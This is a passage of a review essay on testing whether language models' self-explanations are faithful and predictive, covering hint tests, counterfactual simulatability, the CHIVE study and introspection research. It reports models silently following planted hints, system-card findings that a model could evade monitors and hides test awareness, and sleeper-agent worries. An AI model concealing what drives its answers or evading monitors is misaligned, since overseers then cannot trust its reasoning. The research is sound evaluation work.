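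This conclusion was premature, at least for hints. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a replication on thirty models. An automated system developed at Redwood Research ran it under human direction. The models answered multiple-choice questions with one of six hints, including a user's opinion, a small square beside the right option in ten worked examples, and computer code that appeared to reveal the answer key. All thirty models still followed some wrong hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 largely ignored the user's opinion but followed the square on 24% of the eligible questions, and it followed the leaked code most often. The post credits an Anthropic researcher, Fabien Roger, with pointing out the mistake in the cards.

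The newest models in the replication varied in faithfulness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow a wrong hint but rarely mentioned it, whereas the older GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. The open-weight models were the most likely to mention the hints they followed. For the GPT and Gemini models and the latest Claude models, the judge could see only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out the hint. Their scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others.

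All thirty models were also less faithful when the hint was correct. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and still 19 without the questions that a model sometimes got right unaided. This may be because a correct answer is easy to support with sound reasoning, so the model can argue for it without mentioning the hint. Most studies use wrong hints, so if the hints people give models in practice are mostly right, those studies overstate how often models would mention them.

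The score also depends on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 analysed a question of contract law at length, but its trace also stated that the metadata gave B as the answer, "so I should align with that". Claude 3 Opus judged the trace faithful because it mentioned the hint and used it. Claude Opus 4.8 judged that the legal analysis would have led to B anyway, so the trace did not depend on the hint. Both judgments are defensible. Over all of R1's transcripts, however, Claude 3 Opus found much less faithfulness than Claude Opus 4.8, and its figure was close to the one Anthropic's researchers had published in 2025. A model's score may therefore differ between two studies only because the judges differ.

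### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that none of these tests, including their own, measures faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's outputs agree with one another on specially designed inputs, which Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency, but don't examine the process that produced the answer.

A model could be self-consistent without being faithful. It might use one set of parameters to answer and another to explain, with the two agreeing only because of training. In the worst case, a self-consistent model could be a "sleeper agent", a model with hidden behaviour that ordinary tests do not trigger. Looking inside the model might not show whether it is faithful either, because nobody has determined how much internal computation the answer and the explanation would have to share for the explanation to be faithful.

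Like other doubts about behavioural tests, this objection applies more to a pass than to a failure. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves call self-consistency a necessary condition of faithfulness, so an explanation that is really inconsistent with the model's behaviour is unfaithful. The evaluator still has to rule out other causes of an apparent inconsistency, such as an inserted word that made another part of the sentence matter more.

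Mayne and colleagues reply more directly, since they define faithfulness by behaviour. They consider an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. They point out that researchers in explainable AI have long judged simple approximations of complex models this way. On this view, the model's internal process matters only as far as it affects behaviour.

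Which side is right depends on what the evaluator is worried about. A bank that wants to know whether its system penalizes older applicants is asking about behaviour, so consistency across thousands of varied applications is good evidence. The same result is much weaker evidence for a developer who worries that a model behaves well only during tests, because such a model would be consistent during the test too.

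### Models whose reasons are known

When nobody knows a model's real reasons, researchers can edit the model to give it known ones. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) do this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, then check whether each test scores the true explanation above the others.

Zaman and Srivastava measure how often a faithfulness test scores a true explanation above a false one, a proportion they call *causal diagnosticity*. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they make one copy of a model treat her as a researcher and another copy treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer "no", but for different reasons. The evaluator then uses the first copy to test the explanations "No, she is a researcher" and "No, she is a lawyer". A good test gives the first explanation the higher score, because it is the true one for that copy. A test that gave random scores would have a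 causal diagnosticity of about 0.5.

They used four tasks. In one, the model checked facts, as in the example, and in another it completed analogies between capital cities. In the third, it counted objects. One question asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits, after an edit that made the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture. The answer was still two, but the fruits were now the countertop and the kiwifruit. The fourth task required several steps of reasoning. The models were Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, both small. For the main results, the researchers made the edits by putting the false facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations to match.

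Parcalabescu and Frank's comparison included four tests by Lanham and colleagues (2023) that alter the reasoning trace. The evaluator cuts the trace short, replaces it with dots, adds a mistake or rewords it. If the model relies on its trace, the answer should change in every case except the rewording. But Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model that can answer from the question alone will give the same answer despite a mistake in its trace, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the trace misrepresents the model's reasons.

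The table ranks the tests by their average score over the eight combinations of task and model.

| Test | Explanation tested | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP | Reasoning trace | 0.56 | 0.32 to 0.94 |
| Rewording the trace | Reasoning trace | 0.55 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| CC-SHAP | Post-hoc | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Adding a mistake | Reasoning trace | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.60 |
| Replacing the trace with dots | Reasoning trace | 0.49 | 0.27 to 0.82 |
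| Cutting the trace short | Reasoning trace | 0.46 | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Simulatability | Post-hoc | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| Word insertion | Post-hoc | 0.00 | 0.00 to 0.00 |

These results are poor. Rewording the trace was the most reliable test, but it was significantly better than chance in only five of the eight combinations. No test was significantly better than chance on the task with several reasoning steps.

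The top of the ranking is less certain than it looks because CC-SHAP owes its high average to the analogies, where it scored above 0.89 with Gemma but below 0.35 with Qwen. The edits also worked worst on analogies, probably because they contradicted well-known facts about capitals. If an edit fails, the explanation counted as true may not be. Without the analogies, rewording the trace leads with 0.56, and CC-SHAP averages 0.54 for traces and 0.52 for post-hoc explanations.

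The scores near zero at the bottom are also misleading, because they probably result from ties, not from word insertion almost always rating the false explanation higher. An explanation can only pass or fail this test, so the two in a pair usually get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure of the test. When Zaman and Srivastava turned the trace tests into pass-or-fail tests, their scores fell sharply too. On the fact-checking task with Qwen, the score for replacing the trace with dots fell from 0.82 to 0.01. A pass-or-fail test can still estimate how often a model omits influential words, but it's almost useless for choosing between two explanations of the same answer.

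The benchmark also has limits. A fact in the prompt differs somewhat from something a model learned in training, though the results were similar when the researchers changed the model's parameters instead. When the models wrote their own explanations, they often left out the planted fact, and the tests generally scored lower. The comparison did not include the correlational test or the hint test. The correlational test ought to do better than plain word insertion, since Zaman and Srivastava found that graded scores consistently beat pass-or-fail ones. The hint test already shares some of the benchmark's main advantage, because the evaluator plants the cause.

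### When two measures disagree

If several tests measure the same property, they should mostly agree when applied to the same explanations. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning*, applied two recent measures to self-explanations from four models. One averages three checks, including whether the model detects that the input is no longer sufficient after its key words are removed. The other, which they adapted from Madsen and colleagues, rewrites the explanation to support a different answer and checks whether the model then gives that answer.

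The two measures produced opposite results for 48% of the explanations on ECQA, a dataset of common-sense questions. Across all six datasets the figure was 50%, the same rate at which two fair coin tosses would differ. But the disagreements followed a pattern. On school mathematics problems, the measures conflicted on 168 of Mistral-7B's explanations, and in 158 of these cases the averaged measure rated the explanation faithful and the other measure did not.

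The design of the study probably made the disagreement worse. The averaged measure gives a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers labelled the top quarter of scores in each dataset "faithful", however high or low they were. The explanations were also unusual, because the models had answered the questions wrongly and then had to explain the correct answers. Even so, Dhaini and colleagues are right to advise against treating any single measure as definitive. An evaluator who can run two measures should report both results and how often they disagree.

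Different tests can lead to opposite conclusions about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. Siegel and colleagues found that they do. Parcalabescu and Frank compared several tests on 11 open models and could neither detect nor rule out a relation with size. According to Mayne and colleagues, larger models did worse on the concept-level test of Matton and colleagues. The studies used different models and tasks, so each finding may be correct under its own conditions. A claim that one model is more faithful than another is hard to interpret unless it names the test.

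### What developers report

The latest system cards mainly cover a related property of reasoning traces that OpenAI calls monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect from a trace what the model is doing. A trace can be monitorable without fully explaining how the model reached its answer, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour the reader is looking for.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as The Stack noted in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about what the model can do than about what it usually does. OpenAI has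 found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

Anthropic reports a milder problem in its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a passage quoted in the Hacker News discussion of the card, the company describes Mythos 5's reasoning text as "somewhat denser and more difficult to interpret" than that of earlier models, with more jargon. It adds that the model does not always put its awareness of being tested into words. Denser reasoning text makes hint tests harder to score, because a judge has to recognize a mention of the hint before counting it.

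## Does the explanation let an observer predict the model?

A good explanation of one answer should help a reader predict the model's other answers, and simulatability tests measure whether it does. An evaluator can run these tests without deciding which words the explanation should contain or finding a hint that influences the model.

### From before-and-after tests to counterfactual questions

Hase and Bansal based an experiment on this principle in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020). People predicted a model's answers on new inputs before and after seeing explanations, and an explanation method scored well if their predictions were more accurate the second time. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses the same design with both people and model judges as predictors.

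In many early tests of natural-language explanations, the predictor had to guess the model's answer to the same input that the explanation described. This is too easy, because an explanation that begins "Heart disease is likely because" already states the answer. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, used different inputs instead, and called the resulting property counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would infer that the model will also answer that penguins can fly, and the evaluator checks this by asking the model about penguins.

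In their procedure, a language model writes up to ten related questions for each explanation. Human annotators decide which answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. They follow the explanation where it applies and use common sense for the rest. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. The annotators would drop the question about pigs and chopsticks if the explanation were "Omnivores can eat meat", which implies no answer to it. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer. A second score, generality, measures how varied those questions are.

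On yes-or-no questions of fact, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of 77% to 84%. In one failure, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich would be hard to find in Casablanca because Moroccans seldom eat pork. When asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would lead a reader to expect a yes. Across the study, precision barely correlated with how plausible people found an explanation (0.01 to 0.02). Disagreement among the raters can't account for this, since their plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to please human readers may not make their explanations more predictive.

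A precision of 80% is hard to interpret, however, because nobody made the same predictions without the explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanation helped. The score does depend on the explanation's content, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced the model to justify an answer it had not chosen.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

Mayne and colleagues measure that gain directly. Their score is

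NSG = (*w* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *b* is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *w* is its accuracy with it. In both conditions the predictor sees the original question, the model's answer to it and the new question. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is about 27%. If accuracy falls to 0.64, NSG is −20% and the explanation has done harm.

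NSG divides by 1 − *b* because a predictor that is already accurate has little left to gain. An increase from 0.90 to 0.93 is smaller than one from 0.70 to 0.78, but it removes a larger share of the errors (30% rather than 27%). However, the score becomes unstable when the baseline is high. At a baseline of 0.95, one extra correct prediction in a hundred raises NSG by 20 percentage points.

The choice of new questions matters as much as the formula. Mayne and colleagues criticize some of the questions in the earlier work because they test a model's factual knowledge rather than whether its answers follow its stated reasoning. In one example, a model answers that a hummingbird outweighs a pea, and its explanation gives their weights as 2 grams and 1 gram. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. An observer can't predict the answer without knowing what weight the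 model would give for a dollar bill.

The researchers therefore looked for counterfactual inputs among existing records. They sorted numbers such as age into bands, then matched each record with others that differed from it in at most two facts. They kept a record only if it had enough of these matches and the matches had a mix of true outcomes. A 45-year-old man with a given type of chest pain might be paired with an actual patient who is over 60 and has high blood pressure but is otherwise the same. Using existing records avoids impossible patients and allows two facts to change together. The term "real data" slightly overstates the case, because the employee records among the seven datasets are synthetic and the researchers generated the moral dilemmas themselves.

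### What eighteen models' explanations revealed

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of questions and five language models as predictors. Every model's explanations improved the predictions on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.2's explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 34.7%. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen family, but size made no clear difference among the commercial models.

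NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% on diabetes records but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas, where the explanations of several small models made predictions worse and Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. Some failures are unavoidable, because a model that answers inconsistently can't be perfectly predictable. By repeating the questions, the researchers estimated that a perfect predictor could have reached 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

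Mayne and colleagues also compared Qwen models' reasoning traces with the explanations the models wrote for users. The explanations helped the predictors more, although the traces were over five times as long. A trace may contain the deciding fact among hundreds of words about irrelevant ones.

The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors get the new question wrong after reading it. This happened in about 6% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15% for the smallest Qwen model, with most leading models at 6% to 9%. The label is somewhat too strong because the predictors might have been wrong without the explanation too, so these figures are upper limits on how often an explanation misled all five.

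In the trolley case, for example, GPT-5.2 dropped its principle of inaction once the sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 cited the same principle and also dropped it, so both models let the men die in both versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned over $50,000 in 1994, citing her occupation. It then predicted that a Black, divorced woman with the same job did not, though its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

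The averages for the income records don't support the view, suggested by such cases, that models conceal social bias. Changes in education and occupation were more likely than other changes to produce a highly misleading explanation, but changes in race, sex or age were not. The researchers infer that the models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the facts that matter to the task.

### Would another model's explanation do as well?

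Any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer predict the model, even if a different model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows the results for the three strongest models in each family. The last column is the second score divided by the first.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation | Share of the gain that remains |
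|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Self-explanations were better in every family, and the difference is statistically significant. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a newly hired saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude stressed that her job was entry-level and low-paid for someone of her age with her degree. When the researchers edited her details to give her a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Claude did not. All five predictors anticipated each model's response correctly when they saw that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other's.

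But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model, so much of it may have little to do with a model's particular reasons. The predictors tended to overestimate how often answers would change. When the model's answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a different one 35% of the time without the explanation and 18% with it. A paragraph that argues firmly for the original answer could reduce this error even if the argument was not the model's own. The small extra gain from a model's own explanation is better evidence of faithfulness than the overall gain.

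### Odd behaviour in real conversations

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from CHIVE, a system that investigates behaviour that nobody planted or anticipated. In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a short piece of code that produces random whole numbers. It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. The names of the function's two inputs, "max" and "min", had misled the model. When CHIVE renamed them "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30.

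CHIVE first collects 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 then picks out surprising behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses. Next, an agent built on the same model edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 responses to each edited version, and records how often the behaviour occurs. Finally, a model judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's account of the cause, and the researchers keep investigations that score at least 8 out of 10.

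The test questions come from the experiments. Each question is a claim that a particular edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the edit changed the frequency by 50 points or more, and as false if it changed it by 15 or less. They discard claims about edits with effects in between. The wide gap is sensible because, with 30 responses per condition, the difference between two frequencies has a standard error of up to 13 points. The false claims are not easy to spot, since each is a hypothesis that the agent chose to test.

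A predictor reads the conversation and judges the claim, with or without the model's explanation of its own behaviour. The researchers tested five predictors, from the fairly small Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, on the behaviour of two Qwen models. Ordinary self-explanations did not help any of the predictors.

The researchers then trained the two Qwen models on thousands of CHIVE's reports to describe the causes of their own behaviour and experiments that would reveal those causes. The trained explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones. A strong predictor already does well from the conversation alone and gives up correct judgements when it follows the explanations, whereas a weak one has fewer correct judgements to lose. The value of an explanation therefore depends on who reads it, and testing only one weak predictor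 could have made the training look successful.

Reasoning traces do not reliably solve this problem. In one run, CHIVE examined a Qwen model that had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and one trace included the claim that the show was a big hit. But the model picked it in 30 of 30 responses when it was at the top of the list and in 4 of 30 when it was at the bottom.

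### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of model can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Mayne and colleagues measured an NSG of 29% for Qwen3-8B, while Karvonen and colleagues found no gain for the same model. Karvonen and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning for their main experiments, but the Gemma 3 models, which do no such reasoning, still scored well in Mayne and colleagues' study.

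Stronger predictors gain less from explanations. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the two strongest gained about 5 percentage points, and the other three gained 11 or 12. The strongest still achieved only about 23% of the possible gain, compared with 33% to 36% for the weaker three. But weak predictors gained nothing from untrained explanations in CHIVE, so predictor strength doesn't resolve the conflict either.

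Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task may be responsible, which is the most convincing cause. A patient record contains about a dozen facts, and the new question changes one or two of them, so an explanation that ranks the facts is relevant to almost any change. But a long conversation can be edited in many more ways, so an explanation may be partly right yet irrelevant to the particular edit.

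Other results fit this account. When Mayne and colleagues applied their measure to written questions about social stereotypes, NSG fell to 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. The sensitive subject may have contributed, since moral dilemmas also scored badly. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped readers predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. They suspect that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones. A summarizer can give a rule that it applies to every article, whereas a model's advice about one illness reveals little about its knowledge of another.

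Free-text explanations can still help, though. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a case where a model answered questions about a passage. The passage gave a founding date for an Office of Western Medicine, and the new question asked about an Office of Eastern Medicine. Without an explanation, the predictor predicted that the model would give a date. With the model's reasoning, which included the observation that the passage mentions no such office, it correctly predicted no answer.

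The way each study selects its cases also matters, perhaps as much as the task. Unlike Mayne and colleagues' study, CHIVE selects for surprising behaviour, much of it mistakes. A model that misreads a function because of its variable names is unlikely to identify the names as the cause. The comparison conditions also differ. In CHIVE, a predictor without the explanation still reads the model's full response, which may already contain most of what the explanation would add. The test has been hard for every method so far, not only for self-explanations. Three tools that read a model's internal activity also failed to improve predictions in CHIVE, although similar tools had succeeded on models with deliberately implanted quirks.

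Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, report that model predictors may also solve the task themselves instead of predicting the other model. The researchers tested explanations of text classifiers on samples where the classifier was wrong half the time, so a predictor that always solved the task correctly would score 0.5. Predictors that had seen neither explanations nor any of the classifier's answers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, because they tended to make the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations changed their scores little.

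Hiding the category names prevents this shortcut but creates another. If the categories are "Class 0" and "Class 1", an explanation can succeed just by revealing that Class 0 means "surgeon". An artificial explanation that gave only this information outperformed every real method. Poché and colleagues recommend including that artificial explanation as a control and using more cases where the explained model is wrong. Their advice applies to NSG too, because subtracting the baseline removes the credit for solving the task but doesn't ensure that the predictor uses the explanation.

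The two studies suggest that self-explanations help an observer predict routine decisions based on a few listed facts. There is little evidence that they help with strange behaviour in open conversation, where users probably want an explanation most. The two main possible causes of this difference are the selection of cases and the format. Researchers could test them directly by applying CHIVE's selection to the patient records, keeping only the answers that surprised people. If the gain disappeared, the selection of cases would be responsible, not the format.

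### Training explanations to be predictive

If developers can measure how well an explanation predicts a model's behavior, they can train for it. Hase and Potts (2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*) reward a model when its reasoning trace lets a second model predict its answer to a changed question. If a trace fails, the model rewrites it until the prediction succeeds and trains on the new version. The goal is an honest trace, so the model may keep deferring to a planted hint as long as the trace discloses this.

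The method worked well with hints. The main score is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the predictor recognizes that a hint changed the answer, and how often it recognizes that a hint made no difference. A model therefore can't score well by attributing every answer to the hint. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the predictor recognized 12% of the hint-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with under 3% false alarms. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and adds that the answer is probably no. After training, the model's reasoning includes both that most people would say yes and that it will adjust its response to agree with the user.

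The second kind of training used ordinary benchmark questions and related questions that a language model had written, for instance by changing "most" to "least". Prediction accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four main datasets, even that improvement came from changes in the model's answers, not from better traces. The 35 and the 2 are on different scales (a combined score and plain accuracy), but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

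The improvement carried over to new hints and to new datasets that contained hints, but not between hints and ordinary questions. It barely extended to hints *against* an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect, where the score rose from 53 to 57, compared with 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer. Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of data. Evidence that a model now discloses planted hints therefore does not show that it explains itself better in general.

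CHIVE's data is more varied, and one form of training with it generalized further. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models also improved on kinds of conversation that were not in the training, and on planted hints, which were not in it either. But answering a question about a proposed edit is easier than explaining. Users can only ask about the variable names if they already suspect them, so a user who has no idea what went wrong needs the model to bring them up.

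### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) introduces privileged access with the example of hunger, which people can recognise without watching their own behaviour. For language models, Barez and colleagues define the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that a suitably prompted model can report on internal states that nobody could reliably infer from its behaviour. If the hypothesis is true, self-explanations contain information that no outside observer can supply. Otherwise, a strong outside model that has studied enough of a system's answers could explain them as well as the system itself can.

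Mayne and colleagues regard the advantage of self-explanations over other models' explanations as evidence of privileged access. But they compare self-explanations with a fairly weak baseline, because the other model was explaining its own answer, which happened to be the same, and had not studied the first model. The saleswoman example shows that two models can give the same answer for different reasons, but not that an informed outsider would have failed to find those reasons.

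A stricter test compares a model's predictions about itself with those of an outsider given the same evidence. Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the first model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the second did. Song and colleagues found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models actually assign to sentences. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that an apparent advantage in that kind of test came largely from similarity between models. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its guesses about itself tend to be right even without self-inspection.

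Models can also appear to report an internal setting when they are inferring it from their own text. For example, a model can estimate its own temperature, which controls how random its wording is, but *In-Context Neurofeedback* notes that a different model does equally well when it reads the same prompt and text.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the stricter test to CHIVE's data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's, with about 24,000 examples in each case. Neither model was better at predicting itself. Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage in the same two models when they tested them with planted hints. The advantage may be fragile, or it may take more data to emerge when the behaviour is as varied as CHIVE's.

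*Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Researchers trained models on explanations of their original behaviour, and the training also changed how the models behaved. Although every training example described the original behaviour, the models' explanations afterwards matched their new behaviour better. If the models had simply memorized the examples, their explanations would have matched the original behaviour better.

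Even an accurate self-report may not come from introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to have random preferences, which the models could then describe. The training may also have stored a fact about those preferences, which the model recalls without observing how it decides. The paper also describes a demanding standard, proposed by Song and colleagues, that a self-report must be more reliable than any outside method that needs no more computation. The evidence for privileged access does not yet meet that standard.

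Evaluators can test whether a system's self-explanations are worth having before this dispute is settled. A hospital, for example, could have another model read a few hundred of its system's earlier answers and then explain the same answers the system explained. It could then compare how well each set of explanations helps an observer predict the system's answers in new cases.

### Predicting the answer without naming the cause

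Chen and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor has to be human. They point out that a complete list of a model's parameters is perfectly faithful but useless to a human predictor. An explanation can therefore be faithful without being predictive in practice. It can also be predictive without being faithful, which matters more to anyone who uses NSG as a measure of faithfulness.

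An explanation can help an observer predict the model even if it gives the wrong cause. Suppose the man's age decides the model's answer, but the explanation cites his chest pain. Among 100 similar patients, the older ones usually have the same kind of pain, so age and pain point to the same answer in 82 cases. A predictor who follows the explanation gets those 82 right. If the predictor would have got 70 right without it, NSG is 0.12/0.30, or 40%, higher than any of the 18 models scored overall.

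Drawing counterfactual inputs from real records makes this more likely, because they preserve the correlations between facts. Artificial edits break those correlations but create some impossible patients. A reasonable compromise is to use real records but report results separately for pairs in which only one of the suspected causes changes. In the example, all 18 of the predictor's errors would be among the patients whose age and pain suggest different answers.

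An honest explanation can also get no credit under NSG. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 explained that it had picked an option arbitrarily because the instructions required a choice. If that was true, no predictor could do better than chance on the next such question, even with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest asking the model the same question many times to see whether its answers vary.

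An explanation that predicts well for the wrong reason doesn't help an engineer repair the system, because changing how the system handles chest pain would not change its reliance on age. It can also fail a user who only wants predictions if the mix of patients changes, because a correlation in the old records may not hold in the new ones. Mayne and colleagues add that NSG is an average and that their tasks gave models no clear incentive to misreport their reasons, so a good score offers little assurance about a model that has such an incentive.

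## Are explanations stable, contrastive and factually true?

Most tests of faithfulness and simulatability check one explanation per answer, but a model may give a different reason if the user asks again or rewords the question. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same input can produce different outputs and self-explanations from one run to the next, and that removing a comma can change the answer.

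### Asking the same question again

Explanations are consistent if they agree when the input is identical, and continuous if they still agree when it changes slightly. To measure both, an evaluator collects several explanations for one input and several more for paraphrases of it, then scores how well they agree. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ten times each. The models had to write out their reasoning and list the key clinical factors behind their answer.

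Bolla and colleagues compared every pair of replies using two scores. The first measures how similar the two pieces of reasoning are in meaning, with a maximum of 1. The second divides the number of factors the two lists share by the total number of different factors in them, so two lists of five that share one factor score 1/9, or 0.11. Five of the six models scored between 0.79 and 0.89 for similarity, but no model scored above about 0.14 for shared factors. The explanations sounded alike but cited mostly different factors. Some of the difference may be in wording, since a comparison of phrases can count "angina on effort" and "chest pain when climbing stairs" as two factors.

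Similarity scores are also high for texts that have little in common beyond their topic. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), repeated replies from 42 models to the same general prompts had an average similarity of 0.82, and replies to paraphrased prompts averaged 0.78. A score of 0.85 for explanations is therefore weak evidence that the reasons are stable. The overlap of factors is more useful.

Before comparing explanations across paraphrases of a question, the evaluator has to check that the answer stayed the same, because a new answer needs a new explanation. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of questions when the wording varied. In one of Bolla and colleagues' cases, a newborn had a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that the level of parathyroid hormone would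 be low, but after one of three paraphrases it chose a chromosome defect.

A model's explanation can also change with the instructions around the question. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether two records described the same thing, such as a camera, and had them score how much each field contributed to the answer. They tried three styles of prompt: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with worked examples. They then compared how the fields ranked across prompts, using a correlation that is 1 when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6, meaning roughly four in five pairs of fields kept their order. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B often scored between 0 and 0.5. The explanations may still be accurate, because a model may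 actually weigh the fields differently when it reasons step by step.

Some researchers use "consistency" for what Chen and colleagues call counterfactual simulatability. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (2024) describes training LLaMA2-13B on answers that fit its explanations, which raised this kind of consistency by 10% relative to its starting level.

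### Why stability is no evidence of faithfulness

Suppose the model answers "likely" for the 58-year-old man because of his age, but always explains its answer by citing pain that comes on with effort. An evaluator who asks 20 times gets this explanation every time, and still gets it after rewording the description or changing the man's age to 57. The model therefore scores perfectly for consistency and continuity, even though its explanation is false.

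*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that passing an evaluation does not show that a model has explained its decision if a narrator that sees only the answer could also pass by writing a suitable reason. For example, a stock sentence for each answer would pass any test of stability.

Bolla and colleagues removed each cited factor from the medical exam questions and counted it as causal if the answer changed. Only 23% of factors were causal by this test. MiniMax-M2.5 had some of the most uniform explanations, with a similarity of 0.88, but the smallest share of causal factors, 13%. DeepSeek-R1 had the least uniform explanations (0.66 in one of the paper's tables and 0.59 in another) and the largest share, 33%.

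Bolla and colleagues also report that models cited fewer causal factors when they answered more consistently, and fewer when they were right (21%) than when they were wrong (40%). The test itself probably produces much of this pattern. An unsure model often changes its answer whatever the researchers remove, so the factors it cited look causal. In the newborn case, GPT-4o-mini cited its own diagnosis, DiGeorge syndrome, which doesn't appear in the case as the paper prints it. The test still counted the syndrome as causal because the answer changed. When a confident model has several good reasons, removing one leaves enough to support the answer, so that reason looks non-causal. Asking the unchanged question again as a control would show how many of the changes were noise.

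Unstable explanations can still be faithful, because a model that writes a long reasoning trace may reach the same answer by different routes on different runs. But if the reasons vary this much, a doctor who has seen one explanation shouldn't assume that the model always reaches that answer for the same reason.

### Why this and not that?

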